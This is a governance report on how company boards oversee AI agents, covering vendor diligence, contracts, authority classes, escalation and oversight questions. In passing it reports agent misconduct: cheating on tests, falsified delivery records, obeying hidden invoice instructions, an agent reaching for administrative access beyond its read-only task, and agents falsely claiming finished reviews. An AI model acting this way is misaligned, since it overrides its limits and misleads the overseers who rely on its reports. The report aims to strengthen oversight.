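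A shareholder alleged that B. Riley's directors ignored red flags. According to the complaint, they considered the deal for just over an hour and used January projections, although newer ones put Franchise Group's expected 2023 earnings nearly 30% lower. Will (2026), in *Marchner v. Riley*, dismissed the case. She held that poor diligence on an investment is a business risk, and that the exculpation clause would cover a claim of negligent diligence. Alleging that the directors should have known of a problem was not enough. The fraud also took place at Prophecy, and B. Riley's directors "had no duty to monitor the internal compliance of a separate company."

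Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, reads the B. Riley case to mean that oversight duties concern internal compliance, even when a company has a lot of money at stake with an outside party. A manufacturer's directors could cite this reading in their defense if their agent's vendor had invented its security test results. The fraud would have taken place outside the manufacturer, and directors who did not know of it would be in much the same position as B. Riley's.

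The ruling would help much less if the vendor's agent recorded a delivery that never arrived. Will said the duty concerns breaches of positive law "within the corporation", and the false entry would be in the manufacturer's books. The agent would have made it with the manufacturer's credentials while doing the manufacturer's work. It should make no difference that another firm wrote the software, just as Boeing could not have treated its factory's safety as another firm's responsibility because a supplier made the rivets.

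Some cases fall in between. Suppose the builder copies the manufacturer's employee records to its own servers and uses them, without permission, to improve its product. The misuse happens at the builder, but the manufacturer can also break the law by choosing a vendor carelessly, because the GDPR lets companies use only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Directors who knew that nobody had checked the vendor would be in a worse position than B. Riley's directors.

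Will also counted B. Riley's audit committee, outside auditors and outside lawyers as evidence that the board had an oversight system. An independent tester who examines an agent and reports to the audit committee would be useful evidence of the same kind. But a Delaware director will seldom lose money over weak diligence on a vendor. For most companies, the better reason to do it is that they could otherwise take on the vendor's problems, as Marriott took on Starwood's when it bought the company. Banks also have a legal reason.

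### What bank regulators expect

In June 2023, the US Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, a bank should take the most care over critical activities, such as those that would seriously affect customers if the supplier failed. The bank remains as responsible for obeying the law as if its own staff did the work.

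The guidance lacks the force of law, though examiners can criticise a bank whose practices are unsafe. No replacement appears to have followed it. It allows for cases where the bank has little bargaining power. If a supplier will not provide the information a bank wants, the bank should record what is missing, consider whether other evidence would do, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk or look elsewhere. This is also good advice for a mid-sized manufacturer buying from a firm many times its size.

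DORA's equivalent rules bind most EU financial firms. Article 28 keeps the firm fully responsible for its legal obligations and requires it to keep a register of its technology contracts and assess suppliers before signing. For a critical or important function, the firm must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. Article 29 requires the firm to consider beforehand whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it elsewhere. If the supplier may subcontract such a function, the firm must also weigh the risks of subcontracting. Further EU rules on subcontracting took effect in July 2025.

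A bank that bought a loan-processing agent would thus have to examine the model's developer as well as the agent's builder. It might discover that its fraud detection, customer service and new agent all depended on one company's models. European authorities also supervise some technology suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was AI models.

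Neither the American guidance nor DORA binds the manufacturer, but it can still follow the same order, starting with what the vendor can show before anyone signs a contract.

### Evidence before purchase

The manufacturer should first ask which model and version the agent uses, and who can change that. Otherwise, it cannot tell which published tests are relevant. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model.

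The company can then read the model's system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests, abilities and known faults. System cards can be candid, and they are often the only detailed account of a model's bad behaviour. But the developer writes them, chooses most of the tests and usually runs the model with its own tools. The agent's builder may have added other tools that the developer did not test, such as a connector to a bank.

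Outside testing reported in a system card may also address a different question from the buyer's. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR (2026) of its own tests, which used five tasks over 10 business days. METR was testing whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The summary does not assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties. METR drafted it, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A salesperson could truthfully say that an independent evaluator tested the model before release, and a director might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had checked whether it cheats.

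Developers document agents much less thoroughly than models. The Index found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the Index found no information about third-party testing for 23. Products aimed at businesses had the least public safety information, with none in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

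These figures are almost a year old, and the Index counted only public information. A vendor may have test results that it shows to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the manufacturer should ask for them. Several gaps in the Index are also worth asking about. For four agents, including HubSpot's and IBM's, it found no documented way to stop the agent while it was running. For 12, it found either no usage monitoring or only notices that the user had reached a limit.

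Business vendors more often offer certifications, which mostly concern security and management:

- **SOC 2** is an auditor's report on controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period. The buyer should check that the report includes the agent, read the exceptions, and look for the controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate themselves.
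- **ISO/IEC 27001** certifies a system for managing information security.
- **ISO/IEC 42001** certifies a system for managing AI, including how the company assigns responsibility and assesses risk. It does not certify that any particular agent behaves well.

A vendor could hold security certifications and still sell an agent that invents delivery records. Breeze had SOC 2 certification and had undergone penetration testing, in which a security firm tries to break in, but the Index found no published method or results for the testing.

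The most searching public evidence comes from reviews of the developers. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

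A buyer should not read this as a verdict on the agent it is considering. METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with catastrophes, and argues that customers' use of the models is less likely to cause one than use inside Anthropic. A model with a low risk of catastrophe could still pay the wrong supplier every week. A developer can also be right that a risk is low, but for a reason that no longer holds for its next model.

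Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no redactions. The following month, METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the redactions, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A buyer that receives an outside report from a vendor should ask who paid for it, what the tester could see, and whether the vendor could edit or block it.

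### A vendor with vendors of its own

A vendor's security also depends on the software it buys. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. Cathedral claimed to have found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages.

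Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said nobody had reached model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

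By either account, the intruders did not take over a model or a customer's agent. But a fraudster could use a customer's account details to write a convincing email that appears to come from the AI vendor and asks for a new access token. The manufacturer should therefore ask the vendor which outside systems hold the manufacturer's information, and whether any of them also hold credentials for its agent. If the vendor needs several days to answer, it has probably never listed those systems.

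### Testing on the company's own tasks

Published scores usually measure how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. A business that repeats a task all year also needs the model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

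The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Among 12 representative models, the consistent score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although all 12 could nearly always get an answer right at least once. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four attempts in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4).

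The exam cannot supply an error rate for an agent, because the researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong and tested single answers instead of long tasks with tools. It is still relevant to accounts payable because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A company whose suppliers send photographs of crumpled delivery notes should include such photographs in its tests.

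The manufacturer could build its test from last year's invoices, for which it knows the right outcome. A random sample would show how the agent handles ordinary work. A second set should contain awkward cases, such as duplicate invoices, suppliers with similar names and goods that arrived in two deliveries. A third could contain traps, such as an invoice with hidden instructions or a disputed bill that the agent can clear only by recording a false delivery. Staff should run each case several times and read the logs of some successful runs, because the agent can take an improper step and still make the correct payment.

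The company should test the agent with the real connectors and permissions, in a copy of the system that cannot move money. A vendor's demonstration usually doesn't include the company's own data or unusual cases.

An agent that passes a test without errors may still make many mistakes in use. If it handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without an error, and errors are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 40,000 payments a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 400 mistakes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 randomly chosen invoices handled without an error. Running the same 300 invoices 10 times would not be enough, because they may not include a layout that causes the agent to make errors.

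### What the contract should include

The buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Article 30 of DORA is a useful model because it sets basic terms for every technology contract and adds further terms for contracts that support critical or important functions. Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, provide for the return of data, and require the supplier to help with incidents either free or at a price agreed in advance. For critical or important functions, the contract must also include performance targets; rights of access, inspection and audit; notice of developments that could materially affect the service; and a transition period on exit.

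The table adapts these ideas to the accounts-payable agent. The periods are examples for negotiation.

| Term | What the manufacturer could ask for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of discovery, including incidents at the builder, developer and connector makers | The vendor waits until it has finished investigating |
| Logs | A full log of every run, in a usable format, kept for at least a year | The vendor deletes the evidence after 30 days |
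| Audit | A right to test the agent, or to send an independent tester | The terms of service prohibit testing |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice and use of the old version in the meantime | The agent changes overnight |
| Liability cap | A higher cap for unauthorised payments and lost data | The vendor repays a few months' fees |
| Exit | Export of data, instructions and logs; cancellation of all credentials | An old token still works two years later |

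The notice period should start when the vendor discovers an incident. The duty to notify should also cover old incidents, since Anthropic took months to find the one from January. The reseller can only pass on what it hears, so it needs similar terms from the builder, and the builder needs them from the developer. The manufacturer should ask to see those terms. If the developer doesn't have to notify the builder, the reseller's promise of notice within 24 hours gives the manufacturer little protection.

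In the United States, a federal rule requires banks' suppliers, regardless of their contracts, to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more. A payment agent that keeps running but pays the wrong people may not meet that test, so even a bank needs its own definition of an incident in the contract.

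Liability caps often limit what a vendor owes to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the agent costs $60,000 a year and sends $3 million to a fraudster, the manufacturer could recover at most 2% of its loss. The cap does not bind outsiders, so an injured supplier could still claim its full loss from the manufacturer. A large vendor may refuse to raise the cap for a small customer, but the manufacturer can then buy insurance or reduce the agent's permissions. Cutting the agent's payment limit from $25,000 to $5,000 may protect the manufacturer better than any contract clause it could negotiate.

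### After each model update

A test result applies only to the version tested. Developers replace models frequently and eventually withdraw old ones, so a right to stay on the tested version only postpones the switch to a new one. The agent may also change while the model stays the same, because the builder changes its instructions or a connector gains a new function.

The manufacturer should keep its test invoices and rerun them after each significant change, along with new ones that nobody has used to tune the agent. It should decide beforehand which errors would block the update, and compare the errors themselves as well as their number. Suppose the old version mishandled six of 300 invoices and the new one mishandles three. If the six were harmless delays but one of the three is an altered bank account, the update has made the agent more dangerous even though the error rate has halved.

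The manufacturer could have the new version prepare payments for a clerk to release for a week or two, while it compares the new version's choices with the old one's. If the vendor will not promise notice of changes, the manufacturer can run the same 20 invoices through the agent every Monday. A set this small would miss rare faults, but if the results suddenly changed, the manufacturer would have reason to ask the vendor what it had changed. It could withdraw the agent's permission to release payments until the vendor answered.

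## What should the board decide itself, and what should be reported to it?

If a vendor's update makes the accounts-payable agent behave strangely, somebody at the manufacturer has to be able to withdraw the agent's permission to release payments the same day, without waiting for a board meeting. But the board has good reason to decide who may grant that permission and up to what amount.

Delaware law does not specify which AI agents a board must approve, and most of what follows is good practice rather than a legal requirement. Banks and insurers subject to DORA or New York's Part 500 have less choice.

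### Four classes of authority

A board can sort agents by the worst harm their permissions would let them do. The subscription price and the vendor's fame are poor guides to that harm.

| Class | Example at the manufacturer | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Summarises supplier contracts for the purchasing team | Department head |
| Reversible action | Books delivery slots that staff can move back | Senior manager, under the board's policy |
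| Irreversible action | Pays suppliers, emails outsiders, deletes records | Chief executive or finance chief, within the board's caps |
| High stakes | Screens job applicants, signs off pump safety tests, can move very large sums | The board or one of its committees |

An agent's class depends on what its credentials permit, regardless of the task the company intended. PocketOS misjudged what its access token permitted. An action should count as reversible only if someone has tried reversing it and succeeded in time. A design change, such as Railway's new delay on deletions, can also move an agent down a class.

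An agent with read-only access to company data can still do harm. If it can read the payroll file and also send email, it can leak everyone's salary, so it belongs in the irreversible class. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for communications and media, treats access to sensitive data and access to outside systems as separate risk factors. It also covers how likely an agent is to go wrong, which depends on its autonomy and the complexity of its task. The four classes leave out likelihood because it can change with every model update and directors are badly placed to estimate it. Managers should consider likelihood when deciding how closely to check an agent within its class.

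In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted actions instead of agents when it replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Sorting actions is a better method for an agent that does several jobs, but it works only if the software enforces the boundaries between them.

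### Where the accounts-payable agent belongs

The manufacturer's agent can release payments of up to $25,000, and a bank transfer is hard to recall. That puts it in the irreversible class, so management can approve it within the board's caps.

The $25,000 limit is a poor guide to the total at risk, however. At 40,000 payments a year averaging $8,000, the agent sends out about $1.28 million each working day. Suppose the board counts anything above $2 million as a very large sum. If the bank enforces a daily cap of $1.5 million and a clerk checks the payments every morning, the agent stays below that threshold. If the clerk checks only once a week, the agent could send out $7.5 million between checks (five days at the cap), so it needs the audit committee's approval.

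Suppose the finance department also wants the agent to update suppliers' bank details, because clerks take two days to do it. The daily cap would stay the same, but the morning check would no longer catch a diverted payment, because the invoice would be genuine, the goods would have arrived, and the payment would match the account on file. Nobody might notice until the supplier complained a month later. Over twenty working days, payments at the cap would total $30 million. A fraud of that size is improbable, but the extra permission moves the agent into the high-stakes class.

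The committee could refuse the request. It could also let the agent prepare each change for a clerk, who would call the supplier on a known number before entering it. The agent would then remain in the irreversible class.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company might require a person's approval. It also describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. With 160 payments a day, the looser arrangement is probably safer, because a clerk who spent two minutes on each would need more than five hours and would soon start approving them without reading. IMDA warns of this, and suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that nobody is reading the proposals, or that the agent is usually right.

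A cap works even when no one is watching. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware blocks any action outside the director's limits, whatever the agent decides.

The board's policy also needs a cap on the total that all agents could lose. If management runs 30 agents, each able to lose just under $2 million before anyone notices, it has put almost $60 million at risk without asking the board about any of them.

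### What directors need to read first

Directors need more than the short talk that Trans Union's board heard, and much less than Star's 235-page pack. A paper on the bank-details request could fit on four pages if it told the committee:

- what the agent would do, and why a fixed script or an agent that only drafts would not be enough
- every permission it would hold, and the most it could lose before anyone noticed
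- which firms supply the agent and its model, and what they refused to disclose
- how it performed on the company's own invoices, including the cases it got wrong
- who owns it, who can stop it, and how staff would do the work in the meantime
- which risks would remain, and which officer recommends accepting them
- when the approval expires, and which changes would bring the request back sooner

Project sponsors are likely to neglect the first item because they have already chosen an agent, though IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do. The committee might therefore ask someone outside the project to write the paragraph on it. An officer who has checked the vendor's evidence should sign the paper.

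The last item determines how much work the committee takes on. Under IMDA's approach, a small change to an agent's instructions gets a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. Developers release models too often for a committee to consider each update. Management could handle these updates by rerunning the company's tests, and return to the committee only for a new permission, a higher cap or a worse test result.

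### The reporting system

The company needs an inventory showing each agent's class, permissions, vendor and owner, because a board cannot oversee agents that nobody has listed. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends such an inventory. IMDA adds that a central system should issue every agent's identity, so that the company can remove agents it no longer needs.

IMDA would let a company tie an agent to a department instead of a person. A named owner is better, because the company then knows whom to call if something goes wrong at night. When the owner leaves, the agent should lose its permissions until someone else takes responsibility for it. To find agents that employees started using on their own, the head of security can compare the inventory with software invoices, expense claims and active credentials. From the inventory, directors need only the number of agents in each class,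 the number without an owner, and the names of the agents in the high-stakes class.

At the manufacturer, the audit committee is the obvious choice to oversee an agent that pays suppliers, but an agent that signs off pump tests should go to whichever committee oversees product safety. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a memo by Deloitte executive Ammanath, suggests either a new subcommittee for AI or a wider mandate for an existing one. A wider mandate is simpler for most companies. The committee's charter should name the task and require the committee to report to the full board on fixed dates. Without such dates, a board can go a long time without hearing from its committees, as SolarWinds' board allegedly did.

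Quarterly reports would suit the manufacturer, with a fuller review each year. NIST says a company should decide how often to report but leaves the frequency up to the company. Each report should start with what has changed since the last one, including new permissions, incidents and promised repairs that are overdue. The committee should receive a report even when there is nothing to report, because without one it couldn't tell whether all was well or nobody had looked.

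**Immediate escalation.** Some events cannot wait for the quarterly report. Triggers agreed in advance give managers less discretion over what the board hears than Blue Bell's managers had. The manufacturer might use these:

| Event | Whom staff tell first | When the committee's chair hears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an account that nobody verified | Finance chief | Within 24 hours if the loss could exceed $100,000 |
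| The agent falsifies a record or hides an error | Head of internal audit | Within 24 hours, whatever the amount |
| The agent may have broken a law | General counsel | Within 24 hours |
| Someone tries to stop the agent and fails | Head of security | Immediately |

The second trigger has no minimum because an agent that falsifies the delivery note for a $40 part may do the same for a much larger order.

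The US government's definition of an AI incident would be too narrow for deciding what to report to the board. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions that an adversary told the agent to take, so it would not cover an agent that obeyed hidden text in an invoice. The audit committee would want to know about such a case.

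**The manufacturer should have a way to stop the agent.** A pause button on the vendor's website may not cancel queued payments or stop other agents that the first one started. The manufacturer should also be able to cancel the agent's credentials and tell the bank to refuse the agent's instructions. It should test and time these steps at least once a year. If the agent can release ten payments a minute at $25,000 each, a stop that takes 20 minutes could cost $5 million, though the daily cap of $1.5 million would halt the payments after six minutes.

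The person on duty needs authority to stop the agent without asking its owner, who may be reluctant to admit that it has gone wrong. Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work. The manufacturer could require the head of security to confirm the repair and, if the agent is in the high-stakes class, the committee's chair to approve the restart.

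**Independent assurance.** The team that deployed the agent wants it to succeed, so someone else should check the team's reports. Internal audit could examine a sample of runs, compare the agent's actual permissions with the inventory, and watch a test of whether the agent can be stopped. The head of internal audit should report directly to the committee, without the finance chief editing the findings. Many internal auditors have never tested an AI agent, so a mid-sized company may need to hire an outside firm for the first year or two.

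### What the minutes should record

Now that Delaware has narrowed shareholders' access to records, the minutes may be the only account of a discussion that a court sees. An entry such as "The committee discussed AI" is nearly useless. A better entry would record that the committee read a paper on the accounts-payable agent, asked why the agent could change bank details, and told the finance chief to remove that permission by 30 June and report in July.

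The July minutes should then record whether the finance chief carried out the request. An unanswered request is worse evidence than no request, because it proves that the directors knew of the weakness. For an approval, the minutes should record the papers the directors read, the main questions and answers, the alternatives they considered, any dissent, and the conditions they set. RockCyber, a consultancy, recommends also recording which executive the board chose to be responsible for AI risk. The minutes need not be a transcript, but the secretary should write them promptly, since a court may doubt minutes that appear only after a lawsuit.

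Meson warns that if a company adopts AI without documentation, its directors will appear to have abdicated their responsibility. Meson is right about how this would look, but accurate minutes cannot help directors who asked no questions.

### What the official guidance says about boards

Directors will find much more advice on controlling agents than on which decisions to keep for themselves. IMDA's framework, first published in January 2026 and revised in May after comments from more than 60 companies, is the most practical. It gives the job of setting goals, permitted uses and escalation procedures to "key decision makers", a group that includes board members, chief executives, managing directors and heads of department, but it does not divide the work among them. The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes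 that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

NIST's framework is broader and predates most commercial agents, and NIST is now revising it. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the recommendations into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but says they "do not constitute a checklist". Meson argues that the govern function corresponds directly to the reporting system that Delaware's duty of oversight requires. The match is imperfect because, as RockCyber points out, the framework makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. A company could follow that recommendation without telling its directors anything, which was Blue Bell's mistake.

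The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. It says only that its ten practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. Until they are clarified, the manufacturer has to settle these responsibilities in its contracts.

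Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the simpler argument in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already manage this risk in people by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. For models, Nadella wants controls that sit outside the model, audits that do not depend on the model under review, and an authorised person who can stop the model in the middle of a task.

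Microsoft has a commercial interest in what Nadella recommends. Its *Achieving success with AI* (2026) promotes the company's Agent 365 product as a "control plane" for observing and governing agents. The argument is still sound, and it is consistent with IMDA's preference for access controls over written instructions to the model. It also suits directors, who already decide how much authority to give people. Most large companies have a schedule that lets, for instance, a plant manager commit $50,000 and the finance chief $1 million. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) proposes listing every agent on that schedule. The manufacturer could then add its four classes to a document the board already approves.

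Agents need tighter limits than a trusted employee in the same job. Fear of dismissal or prison may deter a clerk from falsifying a delivery record, but an agent has no career to lose. A hundred copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake, while two clerks tend to make different ones.

### What boards do now

The available surveys measure boards' committees and opinions better than their oversight. Ammanath's memo cites a Deloitte survey in which 72% of boards had at least one committee responsible for risk oversight and more than 80% had a risk management expert, but it gives no date or sample size, and the figures concern risk in general. PwC cites data from the research firm ESGAUGE showing that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up only slightly from 15% in 2021. Most large companies must therefore be overseeing AI through the full board or older committees,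 if they oversee it at all.

Directors seem unsure of their knowledge of AI. In PwC's 2026 survey of corporate directors, 71% said AI was the board capability most in need of strengthening, and 40% used AI in their oversight work, up from 35% a year earlier. PwC released these figures in August, before the full survey, and did not give a sample size. Meson cites IBM research finding that 63% of organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. PwC, Deloitte and IBM all sell help with AI governance, which gives them a reason to publicise the gaps.

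Lawyers at Alston & Bird similarly conclude in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies lack the governance structures and director-level knowledge of AI to match their use of it. It is hard to find reliable public figures on how often boards discuss agents or how many directors have had training on them. American listed companies must describe the board's role in overseeing risk when they ask shareholders to vote, but the rule does not mention AI, and a company can comply in a few general sentences.

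### Will boards slow adoption or start managing?

A board that held up every agent for a quarter would be taking a commercial risk, because competitors may move faster. It would also keep relying on the clerks the agents would replace, who make mistakes too. PwC reports that S&P 500 companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat their sector's median shareholder return by 21% between 2022 and 2025, while those that invested less fell 2% short of it. The comparison excludes companies that build AI, and it does not prove that the spending caused the returns, since successful companies have more to spend.

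Under the four classes, management could approve most agents on the day of the request. For the rest, a committee can meet by video between its regular meetings. A company can also start with narrow permissions and widen them. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, according to IMDA. Its developers got the agents early, while GovTech built the controls for a wider release.

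A more serious worry is that directors will start managing. A committee that chooses the vendor, edits the agent's instructions or decides which suppliers the agent may pay has taken over the finance chief's job, and can no longer judge independently whether the finance chief is doing it well. The committee should set the caps, decide the few high-stakes cases and insist on answers to its questions. A committee that approves ten agents a quarter has probably set its thresholds too low.

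### Would the system only produce paper?

A company could adopt everything above and be no safer, because documents can prove a good-faith effort more easily than they can prevent an accident. AmSouth's directors won their case even though the bank's compliance programme had failed, and Boeing's safety committee did not prevent the panel blowout.

There is also little direct evidence that governance arrangements reduce harm from agents. In IMDA's case studies, companies describe their own systems and often report the money or time saved. Nobody appears to have compared incident rates at companies with and without board oversight of agents.

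The value of each arrangement therefore depends on how it would work in a real failure. At PocketOS, a narrower token would have limited the loss, which the written rules could not do. A daily cap, a separate person for bank details and a working stop limit losses in the same way, whether or not the committee is paying attention. The inventory, charter and minutes do not stop a payment, so they are useful only if they lead someone to narrow a permission or repair a fault.

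A board can test whether a control works by asking for evidence that it has been used. A policy that says "management maintains the ability to suspend agents" doesn't show that management can do so. A more useful report might state that the head of security stopped the accounts-payable agent on 12 March, that it took 11 minutes, and that four payments still went out. The committee would then have specific problems to fix.

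## Which questions would show a board that its agents are misaligned or unsafe?

An audit committee that meets four times a year cannot follow an agent's work directly, so it depends on what managers tell it. A question helps only if a well-run company and a badly run one would answer it differently, and if somebody can check the answer. "Is a human in the loop?" fails this test because the manufacturer's finance chief could truthfully say yes whether a clerk studied every payment above $25,000 or approved them all without reading them.

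### Why common board questions fail

Many published lists of questions for boards ask about human control of AI agents. Betsy Atkins' *Questions Boards Should Ask Management on Agentic AI* includes "Where and when do we insert a human in the loop" and "Did we build a kill switch into our agentic AI?" In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Manjula Talreja, who sits on the boards of several software companies, says one of them always asks about keeping humans in the loop. A manager could answer nine of the 13 questions in KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) with a plain yes.

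If a board asks whether a human approves an agent's actions, a yes is weak evidence that dangerous actions will be stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the proposed command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

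The testers were not working on their own systems, and an engineer whose own database was at stake might take more care. Anthropic also published the study in support of an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a board that is told only that "a person approves everything" cannot tell whether its reviewers catch 14% of dangerous proposals or 90%.

Yes-or-no questions are still useful, because a manager's admission that nobody can stop the agent is important information for the committee. The explanations published with the questions are also often better than the questions themselves. KPMG wants boards to find out whether anyone has tested the shutdown mechanism, and wants management to show that supervision works in practice. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking "can we immediately shut down the AI agent?" but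 adds that the company should test this like any other business continuity measure. Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* contains more that a board could check, such as how often people override the AI's errors and how long the company takes to detect them.

Directors can improve many weak questions by asking when something last happened, because a manager then has to find a record to answer. Most of the nine questions below take this form. The sample answers are invented.

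### When did an agent last exceed its authority, and who noticed?

A board can ask whether agents use their permissions in ways nobody intended, and whether the company finds out by itself. The answer should include blocked attempts, because the agent might have succeeded without the block. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, whose task was to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it.

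The committee should request the log of the latest case, the date it happened and the date someone noticed it. It should also request a list of every time an agent used an override or emergency option. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces and found that agents most often broke a rule by taking an exceptional route after the normal one was closed.

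A reassuring answer might be: "On 9 October the agent tried to pay from a reserve account. The bank refused, security had an alert within four minutes, and we have removed the account from the agent's list." "It has never happened" is a worrying answer, because even if the agent misbehaved in only one run in 6,250, the lowest rate in the earlier example, 40,000 payments a year would produce about six cases. A company that knows of none may not have looked for them.

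If a supplier noticed the problem before anyone inside the company did, the committee should ask how long it had been going on.

### Which of the agent's actions can nobody undo?

Asking which of an agent's actions can be reversed shows how much damage the agent could do, whatever the reason for its failure. The committee needs a list of the actions that nobody can reverse and, for each of the others, the date someone last reversed it.

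*The Challenge Sverige*, a television show, has postponed its November premiere until 2027 after an AI agent reportedly wiped the finished season. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* attributes the report to unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, while the producers blame a "technical breakdown". The cause is uncertain, but a successful restoration test would have been useful whatever deleted the files.

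"Everything is backed up" is a worrying answer, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work. A better answer would be: "We can't recall a payment or an email, but we can reverse the agent's changes to purchasing records. On 3 September we restored a full day of records in two hours." The committee should then ask whether the agent's credentials also let it delete the backups.

### Which tasks did agents report as finished that were not?

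Agents often overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check before a software release. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one unopened. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line.

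In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Several developers have since released newer models, but a company can test any model the same way, by comparing the agent's final report with the log of its steps. This does not require guessing what the agent intended.

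*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) shows why passing tests is not enough. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put its work on a different branch from the one tracked by the pull request (the formal proposal to merge the code), so somebody still had to move it.

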